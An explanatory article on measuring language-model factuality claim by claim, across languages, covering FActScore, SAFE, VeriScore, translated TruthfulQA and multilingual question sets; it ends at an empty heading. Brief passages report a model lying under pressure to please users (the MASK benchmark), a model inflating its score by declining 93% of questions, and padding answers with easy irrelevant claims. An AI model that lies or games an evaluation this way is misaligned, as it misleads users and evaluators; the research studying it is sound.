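# Evaluating the truthfulness of language models in many languages and about images and video

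## How an answer is checked claim by claim against a trusted source

A long answer from a language model usually mixes true statements with false ones. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that sentences in biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023 carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences combined pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. A single verdict on the whole answer, or even on one sentence, would hide this mixture. Evaluators therefore commonly split the answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked on their own. They compare each claim with a trusted source, which is material they treat as authoritative, most often an encyclopedia or web search results. The share of claims that the source supports is the answer's factual precision. Papers often call a claim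 an "atomic fact", even when it is false.

Researchers built the method for English text, mostly using English Wikipedia as the trusted source. Evaluations of answers in other languages or about images and video change one or more of its steps.

### From prompt to score

FActScore, Min and colleagues' metric, starts from a prompt with a checkable answer. They drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, across five levels of fame and four regions of the world. The prompt was "Tell me a bio of", followed by the person's name. Biographies suited the purpose because they consist largely of specific, undisputed statements and Wikipedia covers people fairly well.

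Simple rules first set aside abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. A second language model then receives the answer sentence by sentence, together with a few worked examples, and returns a list of claims. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's appearances in three television shows became eight claims, including that she has appeared in *ASAP*, that the name stands for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. Human annotators who revised such lists split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. A claim should also make sense without the rest of the answer, but FActScore was weak on this point. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) cites an extracted claim that begins "His notable film credits include", with nothing to show who "he" is.

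*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the software carries out the remaining steps. It uses a saved copy of English Wikipedia, cut into passages. For each claim, the software searches with the topic and the claim together and keeps the five most relevant passages; in the original set-up, all five came from the person's own page. It then gives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" to a judge, again a language model, and takes the first "True" or "False" in the reply as the verdict.

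Min and colleagues had people do the same work by hand, at about $4 per answer, to test how well the automatic version could replace them. For each of the three systems they tested, some version of the automatic judge came within two percentage points of the human score, though it was not the same version each time. The scores were close partly because errors cancelled out. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were wrongly marking claims as "supported", so it could overrate the answers. A weaker judge made mistakes in both directions, so its average was closer to the human one.

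The choice of evaluator also affects the absolute scores. When Lage and Ostermann replaced the commercial models in the pipeline with open ones, the scores of ten older models correlated with the original ones at above 0.99, but the same GPT-4 biographies that had scored 73 and 60 under the two original evaluators now scored 50. Although these model scores are dated, the result matters for every later comparison because an evaluator can rank models consistently and still leave their absolute scores in doubt.

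For an answer *y* with the list of claims *A_y*, and a trusted source *C*, factual precision is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. The score of a model *M* is the average of *f* over the prompts *x* to which it gave an answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

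### Ten claims

This made-up answer describes an invented person: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1902. She studied at Lund University and took her doctorate in 1931. She specialised in alpine mosses, led an expedition to Iceland, wrote a field guide and kept bees." Claim extraction splits it into ten claims: she was Swedish, was a botanist, was born in Uppsala, was born in 1902, studied at Lund, took her doctorate in 1931, specialised in alpine mosses, led an expedition to Iceland, wrote a field guide, and kept bees.

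The encyclopedia entry supports seven of the ten claims. It contradicts two, since it gives her birth year as 1904 and lists a colleague as leader of the expedition. It does not cover the remaining claim, that she kept bees. Factual precision is therefore 7/10, or 0.7, because a contradicted claim lowers the score as much as an uncovered one. If Lindqvist did keep bees, eight of the ten claims are true, but the score is still 0.7. An evaluator who dropped the uncovered claim would report 7/9, about 0.78, for the same text.

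Suppose the model also writes a biography of someone else with only three claims, all supported. FActScore averages the two answers' scores, (0.7 + 1.0)/2 = 0.85, while pooling the thirteen claims would give 10/13, about 0.77. If the model then declines a third prompt, the score stays at 0.85.

### Support by a named source, and three assumptions

Because sources conflict fairly often, Min and colleagues chose to judge each claim against a source that the answer's users consider reliable, rather than try to score truth as such. This makes the verdict repeatable, since anyone with the same copy of Wikipedia can check the claim. But the score also depends on the source's coverage, meaning the share of true claims on a subject that it can confirm.

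In English, how often claims without support in Wikipedia have support elsewhere is less clear than early work suggested. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three, including one about a memoir that the author's Wikipedia page did not mention. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) judged biographies first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty points, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. For their base model, which had a precision of 35% on web evidence, roughly a quarter of the claims without support in Wikipedia had support elsewhere, compared with a tenth in the sample of 30. That sample is small enough for chance to explain much of the gap. *FactAlign*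 (2024), which presents a method for training models to be more factual, reports that switching from Google to Wikipedia changed little, with a correlation of 0.93 for the number of supported claims. This is compatible with the drop in precision, because a drop that affects all answers alike does not lower a correlation.

FActScore also rests on three assumptions. One is that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. This nearly holds for biographies, where pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of verdicts, depending on which system wrote the biography. Most of their disagreements came from debatable claims rather than carelessness, such as whether Chadwick Boseman was a producer if he produced a single music video.

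The method also assumes, for convenience, that all claims count equally. "*ASAP* is a TV show" counts as much as a birth date or a criminal conviction, so a model can raise its score with easy claims. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it did not know him, and then described what garden designers do. The source supported nearly everything in that answer. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. They treat those drops as an upper bound because their filter also removed claims that human readers would have kept.

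Third, the source must not contradict itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, checked 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. Their system flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with another passage, and people confirmed 23, so an estimated 3.3% of facts (±1.7 points) are inconsistent. They call this a lower bound because the system may have missed some. In one of their examples, an article dates a French duchy to 1515 and a table elsewhere dates it 23 years earlier. A claim about that date passes or fails depending on which passage the search returns. An inconsistency rate of a few percent has little effect on an average over many answers, but it limits how accurate single verdicts can be.

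### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

FActScore needs a Wikipedia article to check claims against, but requests from ordinary users often have no matching article. *FactBench* (2024), a test built on such requests, had to match each claim to the five closest Wikipedia topics before it could run FActScore. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, checks claims against Google Search results. It rewrites claims that contain vague references so that they can be understood on their own, and it checks only the claims relevant to the question.

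SAFE also gives credit for coverage of the answer, the share of the facts that a good answer should contain which the answer does contain. Nobody has a complete list of those facts, so SAFE substitutes a number, *K*, of supported claims that counts as enough. With *S* supported claims, coverage (or recall) is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), precision is *P* as before, and the score is their harmonic mean:

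$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For the Lindqvist answer, *K* = 20 gives a coverage of 0.35 and a score of 0.47. With *K* = 5, coverage is complete and the score is 0.82. The formula penalises short answers more severely as *K* rises, but it does not account for which facts are missing. A biography that reaches *K* facts with minor details loses no points for omitting why the person is famous.

VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, keeps web search and the scoring formula but changes what counts as a claim. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions, advice and remarks such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. Its extractor also reads the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns in the same pass. Human raters who compared the claim lists preferred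 SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. Under VeriScore's rule, fiction yields about 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with roughly two in biographies. VeriScore sets *K* in the formula to the median number of claims across all the models under test, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models shifted the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1.

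VeriScore starts with three possible verdicts: the search results support the claim, contradict it, or are inconclusive. When people judged 320 claims this way, they found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into "unsupported", so nearly all the unsupported claims in their data were ones for which the search had found too little evidence. The audit by Amatya and colleagues is consistent with this. On claims where their two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision figures are probably too low.

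Researchers still use this pipeline in 2026, with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses GPT-5 to run VeriScore. Claim extraction in English is now good, but its results vary between runs. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 claims found one that misstated the answer, 13 that needed context and three omissions. However, when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two claim lists were identical for fewer than half of them. In *ElementCheck* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues regard splitting sentences into claims as a source of noise, so their method judges simple sentences without splitting them.

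### Neighbouring measurements

An answer is factual if it agrees with facts about the world, and faithful if it agrees with the material the model was given, such as a document to summarise. If the document contains an error, a summary that repeats it is faithful but not factual, while one that silently corrects it is factual but not faithful. Checking claim by claim can measure factuality when the source is an encyclopedia, or faithfulness when the source is the document itself.

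This procedure does not measure honesty. The verdict is "contradicted" whether a model gives the wrong birth year for Lindqvist because it learned it from a careless web page or because it knows the right year and is lying to please the user. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by first pressuring a model to make a false statement about a proposition, then asking it about the same proposition several times in neutral terms. These neutral answers serve as a working measure of what the model believes. A statement that departs from this belief is a lie, and accuracy is the agreement of the belief with the truth. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). High factual precision is therefore no evidence that a model says what it believes.

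Short-answer tests avoid claim extraction. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one fixed reference answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A judge grades a response correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and not attempted if it neither gives the reference answer in full nor contradicts it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions, and the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires that Wikipedia support every answer.

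When abstentions are counted as a separate category, an evaluator can report both the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The second figure is misleading on its own. Amatya and colleagues re-tested one specially trained model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its developers had claimed, but only because it now declined 93% of the questions instead of 10%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two. FActScore also leaves out abstentions, so Min and colleagues advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside it.

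A short answer is much easier to grade, but it shows little about how a model behaves over several paragraphs. Precision dropped towards the end of the biography in all three systems that Min and colleagues studied. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones.

### Where other languages and images interfere

English biographies make the long-form method look simpler than it is. Five of its steps change when the answer is in another language or describes a picture:

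1. The questions. FActScore asks about people who have an English Wikipedia page, and the people whom speakers of another language ask about may not have one.
2. The claims. An extractor that works from English examples has to split sentences and resolve pronouns in a grammar that may leave the pronoun out. In a description of an image, it must also decide whether "a small red car on the left" is one claim or four.
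3. The source. A smaller encyclopedia confirms fewer true claims, so more of them end up where the bees did.
4. The verdict. The judge may have to compare a claim in one language with a passage in another, or with an image.
5. The score. An average over answers compares two languages fairly only if the number of claims, the rate of abstention and the coverage of the source are similar in both.

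## Choosing the questions: translated from English or written for each language

Evaluators have three ways to get questions for testing a model in several languages. They can translate an English set. They can take facts that a database or encyclopedia records for all the languages and turn each fact into the same question in every language. Or they can ask speakers of each language to write their own questions.

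Translated questions and questions built from shared facts are parallel, so the fortieth question in Thai tests the same fact as the fortieth in English. If the translation is sound, a lower score in Thai cannot come from harder facts. But parallel questions can be less relevant to speakers of some languages, since few Thai speakers ask about American flag law. Locally written questions cover what speakers of a language might plausibly ask, but if a model scores 50 in Thai and 60 in Korean, the gap may come from the different questions rather than the model.

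*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) used the shared-fact method to build a question set called XNationQA. The researchers extracted facts about nations, such as the region in which a national park lies, and wrote English templates to turn them into questions. They added wrong options (three other regions, or years five to ten off the right one) and used software to translate everything into six languages. This method can spread questions evenly over countries, but the questions can only cover facts that somebody has recorded in a consistent format, which favours places and dates.

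In *Macaron* (2026), annotators filled shared question templates with facts from 20 cultural contexts, in both English and the local language. This allows a strict comparison between the two languages of one context, but not between contexts. As a check, three native speakers per context who had not written the questions answered all of them, and agreement averaged 90.9%.

### Translations of TruthfulQA

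Several groups have translated TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022. The questions target falsehoods that people commonly repeat, such as that chameleons change colour to blend into any background. A model trained on human text may repeat these falsehoods too.

For *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 translate TruthfulQA into eight languages. Three native speakers voted on each translation and accepted 96.4%, and the researchers corrected the errors. Because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 69.8 in English, 72.5 in French and 56.5 in Thai. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored 57.9 in French and 24.6 in Thai.

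Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, used professional translators for Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They class all but Spanish as low-resource, and Basque is unrelated to the others. They considered replacing American content with local equivalents but decided against it because the five versions would no longer have been parallel.

They tested 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Six were base models, which only continue a text, and six were instruction-tuned, meaning that further training had taught them to respond to requests. A judge model trained for the task marked each answer as truthful or not. The averages, in per cent, were:

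| | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, truthful (professional translation) | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Instruction-tuned, truthful (machine translation) | – | 71.3 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Base, truthful (professional translation) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base, informative (professional translation) | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |

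Calvo Figueras and colleagues call the differences between languages smaller than expected, which fits Spanish better than Basque. The instruction-tuned models scored about 4 points lower in Spanish than in English, and 21 points lower in Basque. The loss also depended heavily on the model. In Basque, Gemma 2 27B lost 11 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 29. Human graders, who marked 100 answers per language from each of four models, confirmed the drop. They rated 73% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers truthful and 62% of its Basque ones. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 67% to 34%.

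The base models scored higher on truthfulness in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English because they avoided more questions in those languages (last row of the table), and evasive answers count as truthful. Human graders judged 36% of the base Llama 3 70B's English answers truthful and 98% informative, compared with 58% and 67% of its Spanish answers. In Basque, the base models rarely avoided a question and often repeated the misconception. For example, all of them claimed that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms.

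The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the set to see whether professional translators were necessary. The averages of the instruction-tuned models moved by about one point at most, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But around 100 of the 817 verdicts changed in each comparison, in both directions, often because of a single synonym. Machine translation therefore looks adequate for comparing averages on short questions like these, but the verdict on any one question can easily change with the translation. The result also depends on a strong translation model, which many languages lack.

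### Misconceptions that do not travel

TruthfulQA is difficult because its questions have popular wrong answers. A question may lose that difficulty when it is translated into a language whose speakers don't repeat the wrong answer. For example, one question asks what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States. The common wrong answer is burning it, a belief about American law that a Basque speaker may never have come across. The question may then be easier for a model in Basque than in English, or the model may repeat the falsehood from its English training text, in which case the translated test still measures English misconceptions. Either way, the test doesn't cover false beliefs that circulate only among Basque speakers.

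The translators met this problem in the wording of the questions. Most of the proverbs had no established equivalent, so the translators translated "an apple a day" literally, although the phrase alludes to nothing in the new language. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for, playing on the false belief that the word is an acronym. This only works in English, so they added "in English" to the question. They also replaced "truthers" with the equivalent of "conspiracy theorists". *KatotohananQA* (2025), which presents a Filipino version, reports that another adaptation, Uhura-TruthfulQA, attributed differing interpretations and noisy results to culturally specific questions.

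One response is to drop questions tied to a time or place. Aula-Blasco and colleagues put 529 of the 817 questions in this group and classed the other 288 as universal. Their own set, VeritasQA, keeps the 288 and adds 65 new ones. Calvo Figueras and colleagues disagree. In their tests, every instruction-tuned model did considerably better on the universal questions, some reaching nearly 90%, so they expect that a set made only of these will soon stop distinguishing between good models. They also point out that users often ask about local and current matters.

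Their results support the point about difficulty. The point about users is harder to address with TruthfulQA, because the questions the researchers want to keep are mainly about the United States, even when asked in Galician.

### Questions from local speakers

In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) measured what an evaluator loses by translating questions instead of writing them in each language. For each of 31 languages, they sampled paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited pages of that language's Wikipedia. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from 1 (a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (YouTube), and the researchers discarded topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer. Human translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions written in those languages into English.

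The researchers tested the same 11 models in each language on questions translated from English and questions written for that language. A model's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in a given language. Averaged over the models, the difference was as much as 15 points for some languages, and the order of the languages by difficulty changed noticeably (a rank correlation of 0.78). The ranking of the models stayed the same. A translated set may be good enough for choosing between models, but it is a poor guide to which languages a model handles badly. Most of the models answered local questions better in the local language than in English translation, by about six points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

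Machine translation did worse here than in the TruthfulQA study. It lowered every model's average score by 2% to 34% relative to human translation. Both the translation system and the scoring were different. This study used Google Translate, sentence by sentence, and accepted only answers that matched a reference word for word. Under that rule, a slightly mistranslated name may make an answer count as wrong, while a judge model might still accept it.

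*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that models ranked in a sharply different order than on the English SimpleQA. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 questions in 11 language groups from local sources, on subjects such as mourning customs, folklore and legal history. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first among 21 models with a score of 68.7, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 55.6. Chen and colleagues see these results as evidence that fluency in a language does not bring knowledge of its culture.

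MultiLoKo better isolates the effect of translation because its English and local questions come from the same procedure, whereas MSQA and SimpleQA also differ in subject and difficulty. MSQA's candidate questions were also tried on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and those the models answered too reliably were reconsidered, which may have put related models at a disadvantage. MSQA is also small for comparing languages. With about 97 questions per language group, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about ten points either way.

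### Choosing subjects for long answers

A long-form test like FActScore uses the same prompt for every subject on a list, so the evaluator chooses subjects instead of questions. An evaluator who wants to use the same subjects in every language, and to check each answer against a Wikipedia article in that language, can only include subjects that have articles in all of the languages tested.

This requirement excludes most people. *GeBioToolkit* (2019) counted 148,445 living people in the Spanish Wikipedia, but only 17,285 had articles in all 11 of the languages it compared, and 79% of those were men. Every person in Wikidata has a name entered in English, but only 18.2% have one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili, according to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026). A Kenyan politician with articles only in Swahili and English is excluded from any test that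 also includes Polish.

Those who remain are mostly internationally famous, and such fame is unevenly spread. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) reports that 77.9% of the people born between 1100 and 1900 with biographies in at least two Wikipedia editions lived in Europe or North America. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested biographies in 19 languages, describes its list of people as strongly skewed towards American citizens and English speakers. A model may do well on such a list in Vietnamese and still do badly on the people Vietnamese speakers look up.

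Requiring many languages removes one kind of English bias. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) included only people with articles in more than 25 languages. The only American football player who qualified was O. J. Simpson, whose fame does not come from football alone. Stars such as Tom Brady did not qualify. But while the rule excludes people who are famous only among English speakers, it also excludes people who are famous only among Thai speakers, and they are more useful subjects for a test in Thai.

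### Sampling by popularity

Models know more about subjects that people write and read about often, so a test's average depends on how many obscure subjects it includes. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, control this mixture explicitly. Their set, RiDiC, has 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ordered all the subjects of a class by the number of views *v* that their English Wikipedia pages received in 2024, from most to least viewed. The first *k* of *N* subjects then account for this share of the views:

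$$S(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}$$

The "head" runs from the top of the list to the point where *S* reaches one third, the "torso" runs from there to two thirds, and the "tail" is the rest. Attention is so concentrated that only 81 of the 40,914 rivers are in the head, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. The researchers aimed for 100 subjects from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail, and for an even spread over four world regions. Where a tier was too small, they took all of it and made up the shortfall from the tail. The regional spread was less even than planned, with no African cars and only 18 African disasters.

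The mix of head, torso and tail subjects affects a model's score. Suppose a model's precision is 0.8 on the head, 0.6 on the torso and 0.4 on the tail. If those tiers contain 100, 200 and 700 subjects, its average over all subjects is 0.48. If each tier counts equally, in line with what people read, the average is 0.6. Braslavski and colleagues therefore also report results by tier. In English, precision fell from head to tail for all three models they tested.

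Their controls have limits, some of which they acknowledge. Leaving out very short articles, which could not have confirmed much, favours better-known subjects. English page views are also a doubtful guide to what is popular in China. The correlation between English and Chinese page views was 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for disasters, so a disaster with few English page views may be well known to Chinese readers.

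The mix of cars also differs between the two languages. Of the 1,000 cars, 395 have a Chinese article, including 77 of the 100 in the head but only 220 of the 700 in the tail. Famous cars therefore make up almost twice as large a share of the Chinese test. An evaluator comparing the two languages has to do so tier by tier, or restrict both to the subjects they share.

### Indian facts in twenty languages

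The question set in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers local facts but was written in English and then translated. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from Indian school textbooks, preparation books for civil service examinations, and reference works on law, science and sport. Each has an answer of one to five words; one question asks which river the Ukai project draws on. The same model then scored the question-answer pairs and checked the answers in a second pass, and software removed near-duplicates. Three people reviewed every pair that passed these automatic checks and rejected 20–25% of them. This left 3,471 English pairs in nine fields. GPT-5.4 Mini translated them into 19 Indian languages, which makes 69,420 pairs including the English ones.

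Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86.9% of the English questions correctly, Gemma 4 31B 62.2%, GPT-5.4 Mini 60.1%, and Sarvam 30B, a model trained with a focus on Indian languages, 48.7%. Gemini's lead means little, since it had written the questions. Jain and colleagues tested only Gemma 4 and Sarvam in other languages, and in only nine of the 19. Sarvam's best score was in English, and it fell to 33.2% in Tamil. Gemma 4 ranged from 56.9% in Tamil to 66.9% in Hindi, where it did better than in English.

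Gemma 4's results need confirmation for six of those languages: Assamese, Bengali, Odia, Sanskrit, Tamil and Telugu. The model scores 4.7 to 5.8 points higher in Assamese than in Tamil in all nine fields. One would expect the gap to vary more between separate tests of a few hundred questions, as it does between Hindi and Gujarati, where Hindi leads by 0.7 to 19.2 points. Some of the percentages also do not match the stated number of questions. For example, the Assamese score for commercial studies is 70.1% of 153 questions, which is not a whole number of answers.

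The questions are about India, but they are the same for every language. The Tamil and Marathi versions, for example, both include a question about a folk song from Chhattisgarh, in machine translations that no human reviewer is reported to have checked. Jain and colleagues plan a version in which a fifth of the questions for each language come from sources in that language's region.

### Recent material and leakage

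Published questions can end up in the training text of later models, which may then reproduce an answer they have seen without being reliable on similar questions. TruthfulQA has been public for years, and a model trained on the English original can still use the same facts to answer a translation. Hupkes and Bogoychev keep half of their questions private to guard against this. Another defence is to use material newer than the model.

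*COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) draws on Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. It uses notes on politics and finance from 2025 that other users had rated helpful, written in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.5 turned the posts and their notes into 15,992 claims that make sense on their own, each marked false if the note refutes it and true if the note supports it. The newest claims for each language and topic, 3,578 in total, form the test set. All claims from one post are kept in the same set, so a model trained on the older claims cannot be tested on reworded versions of them.

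That split does not control what was in a model's original training data. A model finished before 2025 cannot have memorised the outcome of later events, but Grok 4.3, a 2026 model, may have. To address this, the researchers offer an automatic procedure that anyone can rerun on newer notes. Web search can also expose the answers. Grok 4.3 scored at most 71.6 without search and 83.8 with it, on a scale that gives true and false claims equal weight. Part of that gain may come from finding the published correction, or articles that repeat it, rather than from weighing evidence.

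The labels also contain errors. In an audit, independent fact-checking agreed with 90.3% of the labels. The claims are not parallel across languages, because the Japanese ones are those that circulated among Japanese users. Each refresh also replaces the claims, so a change in score between releases may come from the new claims as much as from the model.

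## Extracting claims: translate the answer first or work in its own language

FActScore's extractor works from English examples, so an answer in Korean or Spanish needs different treatment. The evaluator can either translate the answer into English and run the English evaluation (translate-then-check) or have the extractor and the judge work in the answer's language (native checking).

### What each route does

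Translate-then-check uses a translation system to put the whole answer into English, then applies the English method unchanged. Answers in all languages pass through the same extractor, source and judge, which makes their scores easier to compare. But the evaluator checks only the translation, so a mistranslated birth year lowers the score as if the model had got the year wrong.

In native checking, the extractor receives the original answer, usually with worked examples in the same language, and returns claims in that language. The judge compares them with a source that may be in the same language or in English. This avoids errors from translating the answer, but the extractor has to work well in every language tested. If it is worse in Bengali than in Spanish, the scores for the two languages can differ even when the answers are equally accurate.

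Both routes can lose information, often at the same points in a sentence:

| | Translate-then-check | Native checking |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Lindqvist", spelled in Chinese characters, may come back as "Lindquist" or something further off | The name stays as written, but an English source spells it differently |
| Gender | The Bengali pronoun *tini* means "he" or "she", and the translator has to choose | The gender stays open, as in the answer |
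| Dropped pronouns | The translator has to supply a subject and may supply the wrong one | The extractor may return a claim without a subject |
| Tense | Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the translator has to choose between "teaches" and "taught" | A claim may lose the date elsewhere in the text that fixed its time |
| Honorifics | Bengali verb forms can show whether a sentence is about the respected teacher or the pupil, and English drops this clue | The clue survives only if the extractor uses it to name the person |
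| Units and dates | A Spanish *billón* is an English trillion, and Islamic years need converting | The figures stay as written, but the source may use other units or another calendar |

### One Spanish sentence on both routes

Suppose a model writes the Lindqvist biography in Spanish, where the verb ending usually makes a subject pronoun unnecessary. In one sentence, Marta Lindqvist meets the geologist Anna Berg in Lund. The next sentence is: "Dirigió una expedición a Islandia y publicó sus resultados en 1932" (somebody led an expedition to Iceland and published the results in 1932). The verbs do not show the subject's gender, and *sus* can mean "his", "her", "its" or "their". A Spanish reader would most likely assume the subject is Lindqvist.

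The claim's subject matters because the encyclopedia entry in the earlier example lists a colleague as leader of the expedition. If that colleague is Berg, the entry supports the claim that Berg led the expedition and contradicts the claim that Lindqvist did.

If the answer is translated first, a system that translates sentence by sentence may write "He led an expedition to Iceland and published his results in 1932". The English extractor then finds no man in the text that "he" could refer to. A system that sees the whole answer can write "she", but this fits both women, so the extractor still has to choose between them. Even if it chooses correctly, it returns "Marta Lindqvist led an expedition to Iceland" and "Marta Lindqvist published her results in 1932", and the second claim wrongly presents the expedition's results as her own.

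On the native route, the extractor may return "Dirigió una expedición a Islandia" and "Publicó sus resultados en 1932". Both are complete Spanish sentences, so the missing names are easy to overlook. Because FActScore's search includes the topic's name, it may still find the right article. If that article describes Berg's expedition, a judge might accept the first claim and credit the model with a fact it got wrong. A better extractor would write "Marta Lindqvist dirigió una expedición a Islandia" and specify in the second claim whose results they were.

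Both problems occur in practice. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) quotes a claim extracted from a Spanish biography, "Ingresó al seminario de Villa Devoto en Buenos Aires", which has no subject. The paper's English translation adds "He" and mistranslates "seminario" (seminary) as "seminar", although the same word is translated correctly in the Wikipedia passage that supports the claim. A judge that took the English literally could reject a true claim.

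### Multi-FAct: nine languages through English

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Korean, Spanish and Swahili, with English for comparison. Native speakers had checked the prompt in each language. GPT-3.5 then translated the biographies into English, and the much smaller Mistral 7B split the translations into claims.

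Mistral also judged the claims against passages from the person's English Wikipedia article. A second check, NPM, measured how well the article predicted the words of the claim, and the pipeline combined the two results. The researchers kept these steps in English because Wikipedia editions differ in size and components such as NPM were not available in the other languages.

To test the effect of translation, they used English biographies by ChatGPT whose claims Min and colleagues' annotators had already judged. GPT-4 translated these into the eight other languages, and the pipeline translated them back and scored them. The score should not change if translation preserves the facts. Across individual biographies, the automatic scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 for the untranslated English. The mean error (human score minus automatic score) ranged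 from -0.015 for Swahili to 0.040 for Chinese.

These averages are good, but translation did not affect all languages equally. The pipeline slightly overrated the untranslated English, with an error of -0.014, and underrated the Chinese versions of the same texts by 0.040, a shift of about five points on a scale of 100. The shift was about four points for Bengali and at most one for German, French, Spanish and Swahili. Chance may explain part of the shift, since the Chinese error was 0.029 in another run. Still, if an evaluator finds a model five points worse in Chinese than in English, the gap may come from the translation rather than the model.

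Errors were larger for single biographies, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.14 in every language, including English. The pipeline is therefore more reliable for averages over many answers than for a single answer. The small average error also depends on combining the two checks. On the translated texts, Mistral's verdicts alone gave scores that were 17 points too high on average, and NPM alone gave scores that were 12 points too high.

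Shafayat and colleagues decided against Google Translate because, in early trials, it did not keep a person's gender consistent through a text. When they compared the two systems over eight languages, Google Translate had a mean error of 0.038 and GPT-3.5 had 0.004. Google Translate's error for Chinese was 0.088, but it did at least as well as GPT-3.5 in German and French. The comparison does not separate gender errors from other translation errors, so it is unclear how much of the difference they caused.

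### A test that began in English

The main weakness of this validation is that its texts were written in English, then machine-translated into another language and back. A Bengali translation of an English biography is likely to keep the original's explicit subjects, calendar and order of facts. The names in it already have established English spellings. Translating it back into English largely undoes the first translation.

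A biography that a model writes in Bengali may leave out the subjects of sentences, use honorific forms to distinguish people, or mention a school that has no settled English name. Some sentences may be so clumsy that their meaning is unclear. The round-trip test contains few of these difficulties, so the loss it measured is probably smaller than the loss on real answers.

A harder test would start with answers written in the language being tested and rated by native speakers before translation. Kim and colleagues collected such answers and found that translating them into English made some judges more accurate and others less accurate.

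### Native extraction in 2024

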